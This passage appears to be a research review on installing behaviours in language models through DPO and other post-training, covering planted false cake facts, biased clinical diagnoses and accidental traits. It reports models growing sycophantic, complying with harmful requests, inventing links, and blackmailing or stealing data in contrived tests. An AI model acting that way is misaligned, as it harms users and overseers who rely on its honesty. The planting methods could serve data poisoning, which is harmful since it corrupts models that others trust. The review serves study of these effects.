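Razin and colleagues found a further cause in how a model scores tokens. The model compares an internal state with a stored vector for each token, so the scores of tokens with similar vectors tend to rise and fall together. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, which predates OLMo 2, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

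The same thing happened in a more realistic test. The researchers wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often. The model wrote two answers to each request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, however, both answers were refusals, and another model picked the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

To find the pairs responsible, they add up the model's internal states over each response, giving $H_w$ for the chosen one and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and compute

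$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. In tests on general preference data, the pairs with the highest scores caused the largest drops in the chosen responses' probability. The number of differences in wording did not predict the drops. In the refusal experiment, training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a demonstration loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop but helped less.

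*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) confirms the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model, where both responses became less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the change to a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the worst token in a response typically lost about 10. If 199 tokens each gain 0.04 nats and one loses 10, the whole response loses about 2. This helps explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the chosen responses less likely. The paper's proposed remedy penalises changes in the combined probability of the two responses, and it improved both chat quality and benchmark scores.

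Displacement probably matters less for an installed behaviour when many different answers can show it. Thousands of different answers about military matters could mention submarines, so one of them can become less likely while the behaviour rate rises. The risk is greater when few answers are acceptable, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests when discussing the damage DPO can do to maths and reasoning. Short runs may also avoid some of the problem. In the vision-language models studied in *ACPO* (2026), the chosen responses became more likely at first, and their likelihood fell markedly only after about 1,000 steps. The follow-on runs by Szablewski and colleagues that used only behaviour data took at most 168 updates and all raised the behaviour rate, so any displacement was not severe enough to stop the behaviour from appearing.

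### Building pairs for one behaviour

The two responses in a cake-facts pair differ only in the false fact. One might say to preheat the oven to 450°F and the other 350°F. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the loss depends on

$$\sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

Both sums contain the same tokens after the same text up to the temperature, so these terms cancel and contribute nothing to the gradient. At the temperature, the gradient on the model's raw scores compares with that of a demonstration as follows.

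| Token | Demonstration | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| "450" | -0.97 | -1 |
| "350" | +0.90 | +1 |
| All others combined | +0.07 | 0 |

The pair's figures exclude the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which starts at 0.025. Training moves against the gradient, so both methods push "450" up and "350" down by similar amounts. The rejected response adds very little at this token because the demonstration already pushes down the model's old answer.

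The larger difference is in the rest of the response. A demonstration also trains the model to reproduce every other token, and with them the author's style. In a minimal-difference pair, the words before the temperature have no such effect because they are the same in both responses. The words after it are also the same, but they follow "450" in one response and "350" in the other, so their gradients differ slightly and cancel only in part. Training can still widen the margin by making the rest of the recipe more likely after the false temperature and less likely after the true one.

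This advantage depends on both responses having the same author and style. For the follow-on submarine and Italian-food pairs, Szablewski and colleagues used Gemini's rewrites as the chosen responses and the originals as the rejected ones. The two responses in each pair have the same content apart from the behaviour, but they also differ in any wording that Gemini consistently prefers, and DPO cannot distinguish those differences from the one the developer intended.

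The example in OpenAI's guide goes to the other extreme, pairing very friendly replies with terse ones written "with no empathy or politeness" to give a fictional company's support assistant an enthusiastic tone. The chosen replies are warmer, but they can also be longer and contain emoji. After two passes over 400 pairs, the average friendliness score rose by 0.45 from 2.525 on a scale of 0 to 4. The original model was already polite, so it probably would not have written anything like many of the terse replies. According to Ren and Sutherland, lowering the probability of such unlikely text produces the strongest squeezing. It would be better to use the model's own ordinary reply as the rejected response and a version changed only in tone as the chosen one.

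### How many pairs it takes

The table compares follow-on preference tuning with demonstration fine-tuning on OLMo 2 1B. It uses the runs by Szablewski and colleagues that used only behaviour data. The number of updates is the number of examples divided by the batch size.

| Behaviour data | Pairs | Updates | Behaviour rate | Demonstrations | Updates | Behaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
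| False cake facts | 2,688 | 168 | 28.5% | 3,584 | 224 | 30.6% |
| Submarines, rewritten text | 368 | 23 | 74.9% | 1,040 | 65 | 75.2% |
| Submarines, generated text | 672 | 42 | 80.7% | 2,688 | 168 | 74.3% |
| Italian food | 2,560 | 20 | 14.5% | 1,632 | 102 | 11.3% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because both methods used the same learning rate and batch size. Preference tuning needed a quarter fewer examples for the cake facts and about two thirds fewer for the rewritten submarine data. In the third row it needed three quarters fewer, despite a much lower learning rate. For Italian food, preference tuning used more pairs than the other method used demonstrations, but its learning rate was four times lower and its batches were eight times larger.

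Each pair contains two responses, though, so the 2,688 cake pairs contain 5,376 responses, more than the 3,584 in the demonstration run. DPO also has to run them through the reference model. Preference tuning therefore used fewer examples here, but not necessarily less computation.

The pattern is also less consistent on gemma-3-1b-it. That model needed 384 pairs to learn the cake facts, compared with 2,700 demonstrations. For submarines, it needed 304 pairs but only 240 demonstrations, though the demonstration run used a learning rate four times as high. With an equal number of unrelated pairs mixed in, both models needed far more cake pairs to reach about the same behaviour rate at the same learning rate: 6,752 for OLMo and 6,144 for Gemma. One possible reason is that most of the gradient cancels in a minimal-difference pair but not in an ordinary one, so the unrelated data have more influence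 on each update. However, the researchers tuned these runs to match behaviour rates, not to find the smallest dataset that would work.

Training on demonstrations worked better than DPO in the emotion experiments by Banayeeanzade and colleagues. A judge recognised the intended emotion in 73.5% of the best demonstration model's open-ended writing, compared with 57.8% for the best DPO model. But the demonstration model trained for 16 times as many steps and on a different dataset, which matched neutral and emotional versions of each sentence. The DPO model trained on labelled user-written texts. The gap may therefore be due more to the data than to the methods.

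### What the rejected responses contribute

Some earlier studies found that DPO generalises better than demonstrations to related but unfamiliar tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether the rejected responses might be the reason. They split the DPO loss into a part that raises the chosen response and a part that lowers the rejected one. They then took the fully trained model's answers to new prompts and went back to earlier checkpoints to see whether each part was pushing the model towards those answers. For a loss component $\mathcal{L}$ the measure is

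$$\delta = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the demonstration loss on the final model's answers. A positive value means that an update on $\mathcal{L}$ makes those answers more likely.

The models were Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, trained on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data. On new prompts from the same collection, the chosen responses accounted for nearly all of Pythia's movement towards its final answers. On prompts from a different collection, the chosen responses moved Pythia towards its final answers early in training, while the rejected ones moved it away. These effects reversed later in training, and Qwen showed a similar reversal on the different collection.

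Removing the rejected part early in training lowered win rates in comparisons of the models' answers, and so did removing the chosen part late in training. Gradually shifting the weight from chosen to rejected responses gave higher win rates than standard DPO on both models and on Llama 3 8B.

This is moderate evidence that rejected responses help with unfamiliar prompts. The measure shows only whether a component moved the model towards its final state, which may not be an improvement. Both prompt collections also concern general helpfulness, so the shift between them is fairly mild. The result may not apply to a narrow behaviour, because the rejected responses dominated only late in training, and a run of 23 updates on near-identical pairs might never reach that phase. A more direct test would train models with and without the rejected responses, match their behaviour rates, and compare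 them on unfamiliar kinds of trigger prompt.

### On-policy pairs and other variants

In on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote both responses. In the original recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses and people choose between them. Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing with on-policy pairs, since the model was reasonably likely to give the rejected response. The risk remains, though, because the pairs in the refusal experiment were also on-policy. The two responses still have to differ in the target behaviour.

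Pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour are hard to sample when the behaviour is rare. If a model shows it in a share $r$ of responses, two independent samples form such a pair with probability $2r(1-r)$. For OLMo's original submarine rate of 20.7%, this is about one pair in three, but for Italian food, at 3.0%, it is fewer than 6 in 100. The developer can instead sample the chosen response with an instruction to show the behaviour and the rejected response without that instruction.

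When the preference pairs come from another source, OpenAI recommends fine-tuning on some of the chosen responses before running DPO. The model then starts DPO closer to the text it will learn from, so the updates can be smaller. However, this first step also pushes the model to copy the style of the responses, which minimal-difference pairs avoid. Szablewski and colleagues skipped it, and OLMo still learned even the false cake facts, which it had originally stated in only 3.2% of its responses.

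Other variants change the loss. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the two responses' average log-probability per token, with a required margin between them. It therefore trains the model until the chosen response is clearly more likely by this measure, whereas DPO's loss depends only on how much the responses' log-probabilities have changed since training began. Without the reference model, nothing in SimPO's loss keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

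KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) trains on individual responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, which suits a developer who has a log of good and bad answers to different prompts. But shared wording no longer cancels within a pair, so the desirable and undesirable sets need to be similar overall in style and subject. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO causes likelihood displacement.

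## What changes when the behaviour data joins the model's main preference-tuning stage?

Integrated preference tuning uses the same DPO loss as a follow-on stage does, but the behaviour pairs make up only a few per cent of the data, and the model learns the behaviour alongside everything else in the stage. Szablewski and colleagues designed the method to imitate the effect of a developer's ordinary preference data favouring some behaviour. Cases where this has happened by accident are some of the best evidence on how the main preference stage shapes a model.

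### Rerunning the stage

The developer starts from the checkpoint from just before preference tuning and alters or adds a small share of the preference pairs. The developer then reruns the whole stage on the combined data, with everything else unchanged.

Szablewski and colleagues used 128 pairs per update and went through the data at most once. They ended some integrated runs early to keep behaviour rates matched. The OLMo run with generated submarine text stopped after 230,400 pairs, and the Gemma run for Italian food stopped after 153,600. Stopping early limits the strength of the behaviour but also cuts short the model's ordinary preference training. That matters little for a research model, but a company preparing a product would probably prefer to change the number of behaviour pairs instead.

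### Four ways to make the data

Szablewski and colleagues considered four ways to put a behaviour into the preference data.

| Route | What the developer does | What it requires | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping labels | Marks the rejected response as chosen if only that response shows the behaviour | Pairs that already differ in the behaviour | Early experiments only |
| Rewriting chosen responses | Has a language model add the behaviour to the chosen response and leaves the rejected one alone | Trigger prompts in the original data | Italian food |
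| Adding rewritten pairs | Takes pairs from another dataset, adds the behaviour to the chosen response and keeps the old version as the rejected one | Trigger prompts in some other preference dataset | Submarines |
| Generating new pairs | Has a language model write the prompt and both responses | Nothing from existing data | Cake facts and a second submarine set |

Swapping labels is the simplest method because nobody has to write new responses. The researchers abandoned it partly because it works only if the behaviour already appears in enough rejected responses. Very few rejected responses will recommend baking a cake at 450°F, for example. Swapping also trains the model against the original reason for the label. Suppose a judge rejected an answer about naval strategy because it was inaccurate, and the answer also mentions submarines. After the swap, the pair trains the model to prefer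 inaccurate answers as well as answers that mention submarines.

Rewriting avoids this problem because the better answer stays on the chosen side. For Italian food, the researchers altered about 1.2% of the data, or some 4,500 pairs, and varied the rewriting prompts so that the new responses would not all share one style. However, the rejected response usually comes from a different model, so the food preference may be only one of several differences between the two responses. In the follow-on pairs, it was nearly the only difference. Rewriting also requires suitable prompts in the original data, which are likely to exist for food but not for a particular company's refund policy.

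Adding pairs from another dataset gives a wider choice of prompts. The submarine run gained 6,982 pairs this way, which made up 1.81% of the enlarged dataset. These pairs have the same form as the follow-on submarine pairs. Generating new pairs removes the remaining limits on subject and format and gives the most control over how the responses differ. But one model writes all the new text, including the prompts, so the behaviour pairs may look noticeably different from the rest of the data.

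### What the rerun costs

Both runs on OLMo 2 1B drew on the same set of cake pairs, so the cake facts allow a direct comparison with a follow-on stage. The table gives the settings from Szablewski and colleagues, along with the number of updates and pairs per update calculated from those settings.

| | Integrated | Follow-on |
|---|---|---|
| Cake pairs | about 9,000 (2.4%) | 2,688 (100%) |
| All pairs | 378,301 | 2,688 |
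| Batch size | 128 | 16 |
| Updates | about 2,960 | 168 |
| Cake pairs per update | about 3 | 16 |
| Learning rate | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Behaviour rate | 30.6% | 28.5% |

The integrated run processed about 140 times as many pairs to install the behaviour at roughly the same strength. It also used more than three times as many cake pairs.

The integrated run uses more behaviour pairs than the follow-on run to make up for each pair's smaller effect on the model's weights. Each update follows the average gradient over its batch, and one pair counts for 1/128 of that average in the integrated run, compared with 1/16 in the follow-on run. The integrated run's learning rate is also four times lower, so each behaviour pair moves the weights about 32 times less. Raising the learning rate would also change how the model learns from the other 97.6% of the data, so the main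 way to strengthen the behaviour is to add more behaviour pairs.

By this rough calculation, the integrated run pushed the model towards the false facts about a tenth as hard in total as the follow-on run did, yet its behaviour rate was slightly higher. This may be partly because a DPO pair loses influence once the model separates its two responses well, so the later pairs in the follow-on run may have added little. Many optimisers also rescale each update, which makes the learning rates hard to compare directly.

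The Italian-food runs are easier to compare because they used the same batch size and learning rate. The integrated run used about 4,500 pairs and reached a behaviour rate of 11.5%, while the follow-on run used 2,560 and reached 14.5%. Dilution would cause a gap in this direction, but the two runs took their pairs from different sources and the gap could be due to chance. Dilution had less consistent effects in the follow-on runs. Mixing in unrelated data greatly increased the number of pairs OLMo needed for cake, but for submarines the number fell from 368 to 320.

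The absolute cost is modest for small models. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports running the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 over its full preference dataset in about 12 hours on one H100 processor, or roughly $30 of computing time. DPO also has to run the reference model and calculate gradients, so a full training run would probably cost several times as much. The bigger inconvenience is that every change to the behaviour data requires another full run, whereas a developer could try dozens of follow-on runs for the same money.

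### Larger shares and broader traits

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits in a larger share of the data and at two stages. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the post-training data for OLMo 3. The five traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show the trait. They also generated preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with the trait in the chosen response and a neutral answer as the rejected one.

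In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the goblin model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, even on unrelated subjects, which is about ten times the share of the data that was altered. The DPO loss may explain this. An ordinary preference pair does almost nothing to lower the probability of goblins because neither response mentions them, whereas in SFT every ordinary example without a goblin lowers it slightly. Unrelated preference data can therefore slow the learning of a behaviour without limiting how often it appears.

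Bhalla and colleagues also altered the SFT data because the original model never showed some of the traits. They argue that if a behaviour is too unlikely after SFT, preference training almost certainly cannot teach it without damaging the model's other abilities. The cake experiments are consistent with this, because OLMo occasionally stated the false facts even before training. If the model never shows a behaviour, a developer would probably need to add demonstrations of it to the SFT stage and then rerun both stages.

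### Behaviours nobody chose

If a few thousand planted pairs can install a behaviour, pairs that favour a behaviour by accident should be able to install it too. Goodfire found an example in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused certain harmful requests, but the DPO checkpoint often complied if the user added a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, and both checkpoints always refused it as written. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added at the end, the SFT checkpoint still always refused, but the DPO checkpoint complied in 95% of 100 attempts. The effect was even stronger in OLMo 2 32B.

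The way the preference data was built is a plausible explanation. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. When a prompt gave detailed instructions on tone and format, an answer that followed them may have scored higher than a refusal, even if the request was harmful.

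Goodfire used the SFT checkpoint's internal states to find the responsible pairs. It took 150 prompts on which only the DPO checkpoint complied and averaged the difference between the internal states for the two checkpoints' responses. It then calculated the same kind of difference for each training pair, chosen minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the direction of that average. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one declined.

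Goodfire tested this ranking by changing the data and rerunning DPO from the SFT checkpoint. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63% on 120 real user prompts. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead cut harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered the score on a maths test. Label swapping is therefore workable when the data already contain plenty of pairs that differ in the behaviour, as they do for refusals. The slightly lower maths score fits the concern that swapping also reverses other useful lessons.

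Removing every pair that involved any of four source models worked best, with a reduction of 84%. But this is a much blunter change, since it would remove more than a third of the data if all 20 models contributed equally. The different ranking methods also picked different sets of four models, so the result doesn't show that four particular models were the cause.

Dolci has similar problems, although its makers were trying to build the best assistant they could. It contains about 260,000 preference pairs, and Goodfire reports several side effects of training on it:

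- Models became more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction.
- They gave more web links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and the links were almost always invented.
- They praised users for nonsensical theories about physics, even though sycophancy hardly changed overall.
- They wrote enthusiastic stories about a pond in which characters pass gas and the fish die, because the chosen responses in one small cluster of fan fiction did the same.

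Developers are unlikely to have a test for the last of these. The physics result is more worrying, because a general sycophancy test existed and failed to detect the problem.

Preference datasets are also noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, it agreed with the original choice in only 70–80% of pairs. Reward models make mistakes too, so the disputed labels are not necessarily wrong, but their share is far larger than the 1–2% of pairs that installed the behaviours in OLMo 2 1B. Random errors largely cancel out during training, but a small group of pairs that all favour the same thing does not. A developer who adds behaviour data adds one consistent signal to a mixture that already contains many, including some that nobody has noticed.

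### Combined signals in production models

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty in April 2025. After it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, users found that the model had become sycophantic. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company normally tests many small post-training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably favoured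 agreeable answers.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several rewards, not DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and called its explanation an early assessment. But integrated preference tuning has the same practical problem. The effect of a new signal depends on the other signals in the same training stage, so testing it alone can be misleading. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the release.

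ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins shows how an accidental behaviour can also pass from one model to the next. After rewarding the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI reused responses generated during training as SFT data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, whose SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. Rerunning one stage would not have removed the behaviour, because it had already entered the data for another.

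### Which stage sets the behaviour?

Some studies suggest that the main preference stage has little influence on a model's character. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models expressed during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

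SFT changed these probabilities quickly. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions and answers, raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. In each case the model moved towards the most common stance in its data.

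Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect. On one of them, DPO changed the probabilities for abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes from preference training minimal, which is a little too strong because SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 0.27.

The changes were probably small because the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by generating pairs for 9,453 prompts in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the chosen responses were supportive, DPO increased support for immigration by 0.53, more than SFT had changed any stance in the examples above. SimPO increased it by 0.15, and a standard reinforcement-learning method did not change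 it. When the chosen responses opposed immigration, which the model rarely did after SFT, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. These results give a reason to expect integrated preference tuning to work, as long as the responses in each pair differ clearly in the target behaviour and the model already shows that behaviour sometimes.

Evidence from much larger models also points to SFT. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them Gemini's usual SFT but none of the later training stages. The resulting models closely resembled the released ones in tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks. This surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

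The later stages changed these properties little in Gemini, but this result doesn't rule out larger changes. OLMo 2 7B clearly became more willing to comply with harmful requests during DPO, because its preference data contained many pairs that rewarded compliance.

SFT data can also carry over the results of an earlier model's preference training or reinforcement learning. In a follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the responses came from the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model picked up two of Gemini's traits, a tendency to doubt that the year is 2026 and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. It picked up neither when trained on OLMo's original responses to the same prompts. So a trait that first arose late in one model's training could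 appear to come from SFT in the next model.

Removing a trait from SFT data was difficult. Replacing Gemini's responses on the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date largely removed the doubts about the year, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Rosser and Lee found something similar with OLMo 3 7B in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026). They tested seven behaviours, including bold formatting, a liberal political lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each one, they removed the 10% or 25% of SFT examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. For nearly all of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

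Training only on coding problems did not increase refusals, but it brought out most of the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned many of these habits before SFT, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any SFT data would bring them out. They used a reduced version of the SFT stage, with an adapter and 1% of the data, and fewer than half of the resulting model's answers were usable, so the finding is less certain for full training.

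Their result can be compared with Goodfire's 63% reduction, since the behaviour Goodfire filtered out also involved refusal. Goodfire's methods only partly removed the invented links and the flattery about physics. Adding a behaviour through a small share of preference pairs seems considerably easier than removing one by deleting the data that appear to cause it.

### What open pipelines make possible

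For most of these experiments, Goodfire needed the individual preference pairs, the checkpoint from before DPO and the settings for rerunning that stage. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) has released all three for OLMo 3, along with its standard capability tests. Researchers can change one part of the process and compare the result with the official checkpoint to see what effect the change had.

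The same access lets a developer who wants to install a behaviour search the original data for pairs that already favour or oppose it. They may also be able to check for unintended effects before training. Goodfire passed preference data through a model and compared the concepts represented in its internal states for the chosen and rejected responses. It used this comparison to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, and the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models learned. A developer could run the same check on a planned mixture before running the full stage.

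## Does the behaviour appear where it should and nowhere else?

Training can fail to produce a behaviour where it should, or have effects elsewhere, in three ways. Suppose the supermarket assistant was trained to suggest seasonal produce using only questions about dinner. The behaviour may not transfer beyond prompts much like the training ones, so the assistant ignores produce when a customer is planning a picnic. It may leak onto unrelated prompts, so the assistant recommends asparagus in an answer about a refund. Or the training may spread to behaviours that were not in the training data, so the assistant starts pressuring customers to buy things in general.

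### Leakage onto unrelated prompts

Leakage was low for the three harmless habits that Szablewski and colleagues installed. In their main results, the trained models showed the target behaviour on an average of 0.14% of general chat prompts, and on 1.0% in the worst case. Unmodified models averaged 0.02%, which the researchers attribute to mistakes by the judge and a few unsuitable prompts. With about 1,000 chat prompts, 0.14% is one or two responses and 1.0% is about ten, too few to rank the seven recipes with much confidence.

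The small models that received an instruction instead of training leaked far more, at up to 12.5%, probably partly because the instruction is present in every conversation, even those where it doesn't apply.

The low figures for the trained models are slightly surprising, because three of the seven recipes used only behaviour data, with nothing to penalise the habit on other prompts. But the runs were short, and the habits are closely tied to their subjects: an answer about tax, for example, rarely calls for an oven temperature. Habits that fit almost any response, such as mentioning goblins, are probably more likely to appear on unrelated prompts.

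### Contrast examples

Contrast examples are a stricter test of leakage than general chat prompts. Each one copies a trigger prompt almost exactly but leaves out the trigger, so the model should respond normally. Wang and colleagues built clinical cases this way for three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, choosing aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. If a model diagnoses arthritis just as often when the patient is changed to a man, it has learned to favour the diagnosis regardless of sex.

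Contrast examples can also serve as training data. In DPO, the developer marks the response with the behaviour as chosen on the trigger prompt and as rejected on the near-copy. Suppose training raises the log-probability of responses with the behaviour, relative to normal ones, by $\delta$ on every prompt. With trigger pairs alone, the loss per pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\delta)$. It falls as $\delta$ grows, so the model can do well without paying any attention to the trigger. With one contrast pair for every trigger pair, the combined loss is

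$$-\log\sigma(\beta\delta) - \log\sigma(-\beta\delta)$$

This is smallest at $\delta = 0$, where it equals $2\ln 2 = 1.39$, so the model can reduce the loss below that only by treating the two prompts differently. At $\beta = 0.05$, shifting 20 nats towards the behaviour on the trigger prompt and 20 nats away from it on the near-copy lowers the loss to 0.63.

The proportion of contrast pairs matters because, with nine trigger pairs for each contrast pair, a uniform shift again reduces the loss until $\beta\delta$ reaches $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.

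Stating an exception as a rule may be less reliable than demonstrating it. De la Fuente and Conmy began the responses of six open models with short rules about when to put an answer in a box. Rules that named a category to box increased boxing in that category in all six models, but some models still boxed maths answers after a rule that excluded maths. Because the experiment tested instructions rather than training, it is only weak evidence about how to train an exception.

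### The boxed-answer experiment

Training examples can also leave a behaviour too narrow, as when a model trained on boxed maths solutions rarely boxed its other answers. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 write 150 simple maths word problems with worked solutions that ended in a boxed answer, then trained an adapter for Qwen3-4B on them for ten epochs. They tested the model on maths and seven other areas, including gift advice, factual questions and technical help. A response counted as boxed only if it contained a complete, non-empty box.

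The researchers then added the same sentence to the start of every training response and left the rest almost unchanged. The table shows how often the models boxed their answers outside maths. The main figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training responses | Non-maths answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Boxed maths solutions only | 10.3% |
| With other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |
| With "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
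| With "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| With a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with the boxed answer left out of the loss | 97.4% |

The rule made transfer almost universal. The last row shows that the model didn't need direct training on the box, because training on the other tokens, including the rule, was enough. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that the model writes the rule and then continues consistently with it. Starting an answer with the rule at test time also made boxing more likely, which supports this explanation. The rule didn't have to come first. In a separate run with Qwen3.5-4B, where paraphrases of the rule appeared in any of the first five sentences, the model boxed 95.6% of its non-maths answers.

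There is no established explanation for the 62.5% for a sentence that never mentions boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy point out that this sentence may encourage the model to treat any prompt as a problem with a formatted answer. Alternatively, the model may learn to open all its answers with the fixed sentence, which then cues the box because the two always appeared together in training. That could explain why any fixed sentence helps, but not why some help three times as much as others.

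The experiment is better evidence for stating a rule than for explaining one. "I always put my final answer in a box" gives no reason, and the researchers call it a deliberately weak stand-in for reasoning. A customer-service assistant that stated its house rule in every reply would also be annoying, so the developer would want training that teaches it to follow the rule without stating it.

### Teaching the reasons for a behaviour

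The boxing experiment was a small-scale version of an idea from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of their fictional dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the assistant always declined reduced the rate only to 15%.

Next, they used prompt distillation with instructions about ethics and transparency. The assistant still declined every time but was more likely to discuss its values when it did. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

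The dataset of advice on users' own ethical problems matched the 3% misbehaviour rate with only 3 million tokens. In the final and most important step of making it, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without this step, but only 2% without an earlier step that improved the users' questions.

These comparisons show that response quality matters a lot, but they don't isolate the reasons. A response written under instructions to be transparent and defer to people may differ in its advice and tone as well as its explanation.

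De la Fuente and Conmy tried to separate generalisation to relevant prompts from leakage into unrelated ones, using a behaviour closer to a character trait. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on advice that gave weight to animal suffering. Two versions of the training data both recommended moving a harmless spider outdoors, but the first explained that the spider might be able to suffer, while the second explained that moving it avoids a mess. The first version produced more concern for animals on new prompts. The model still gave ordinary answers to questions about coding and scientific facts, so the stronger trait did not obviously leak.

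Some of the difference in this comparison is built into the measure, because the judge scored how much concern for animals each response expressed, and such expressions had been removed from the second version's training data. A better test would be whether the model recommends different actions when kindness to the animal requires giving something up.

Anthropic's results also show that a behaviour can become tied to an incidental feature of training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good conduct apparently did not fully carry over from the character called Claude to other characters. More varied training data seems to help. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement learning, the model improved somewhat faster on the test scenarios, even though none of the training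 tasks required the tools.

### Adding a stage of documents

Developers can also improve transfer by teaching the model about the desired character before showing it examples. In alignment midtraining, they continue training the base model on articles, stories and other documents about how an AI should behave, then post-train it as usual. They hope that demonstrating a few behaviours will then lead the model to adopt the whole character.

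*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that extra text about well-behaved AI improved alignment scores, and that the improvement survived SFT and DPO. Adding the text only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Kutasov and colleagues report a larger practical effect. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with fictional stories that portrayed admirable AIs but were not about blackmail, reduced an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

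Model Spec Midtraining, which Li, Wichers and colleagues introduced in May 2026, applies this idea to a written specification of the model's values. In one version, Qwen3-32B trains on synthetic documents about the philosophy of impermanence before it trains on the answers by Claude Opus. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the released models on their scenarios about murder and data theft, which are far from philosophical conversation. The model trained only on the answers misbehaved in 12.3% of cases, and the model trained on both the documents and the answers did so in 4.3%.

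The average combines two tests whose results moved in opposite directions. With the extra stage, data theft fell from 20.0% to zero, but murder rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. The rise is only about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but all the evidence for broader transfer comes from the data theft test. The midtrained model also kept more of its behaviour during later training.

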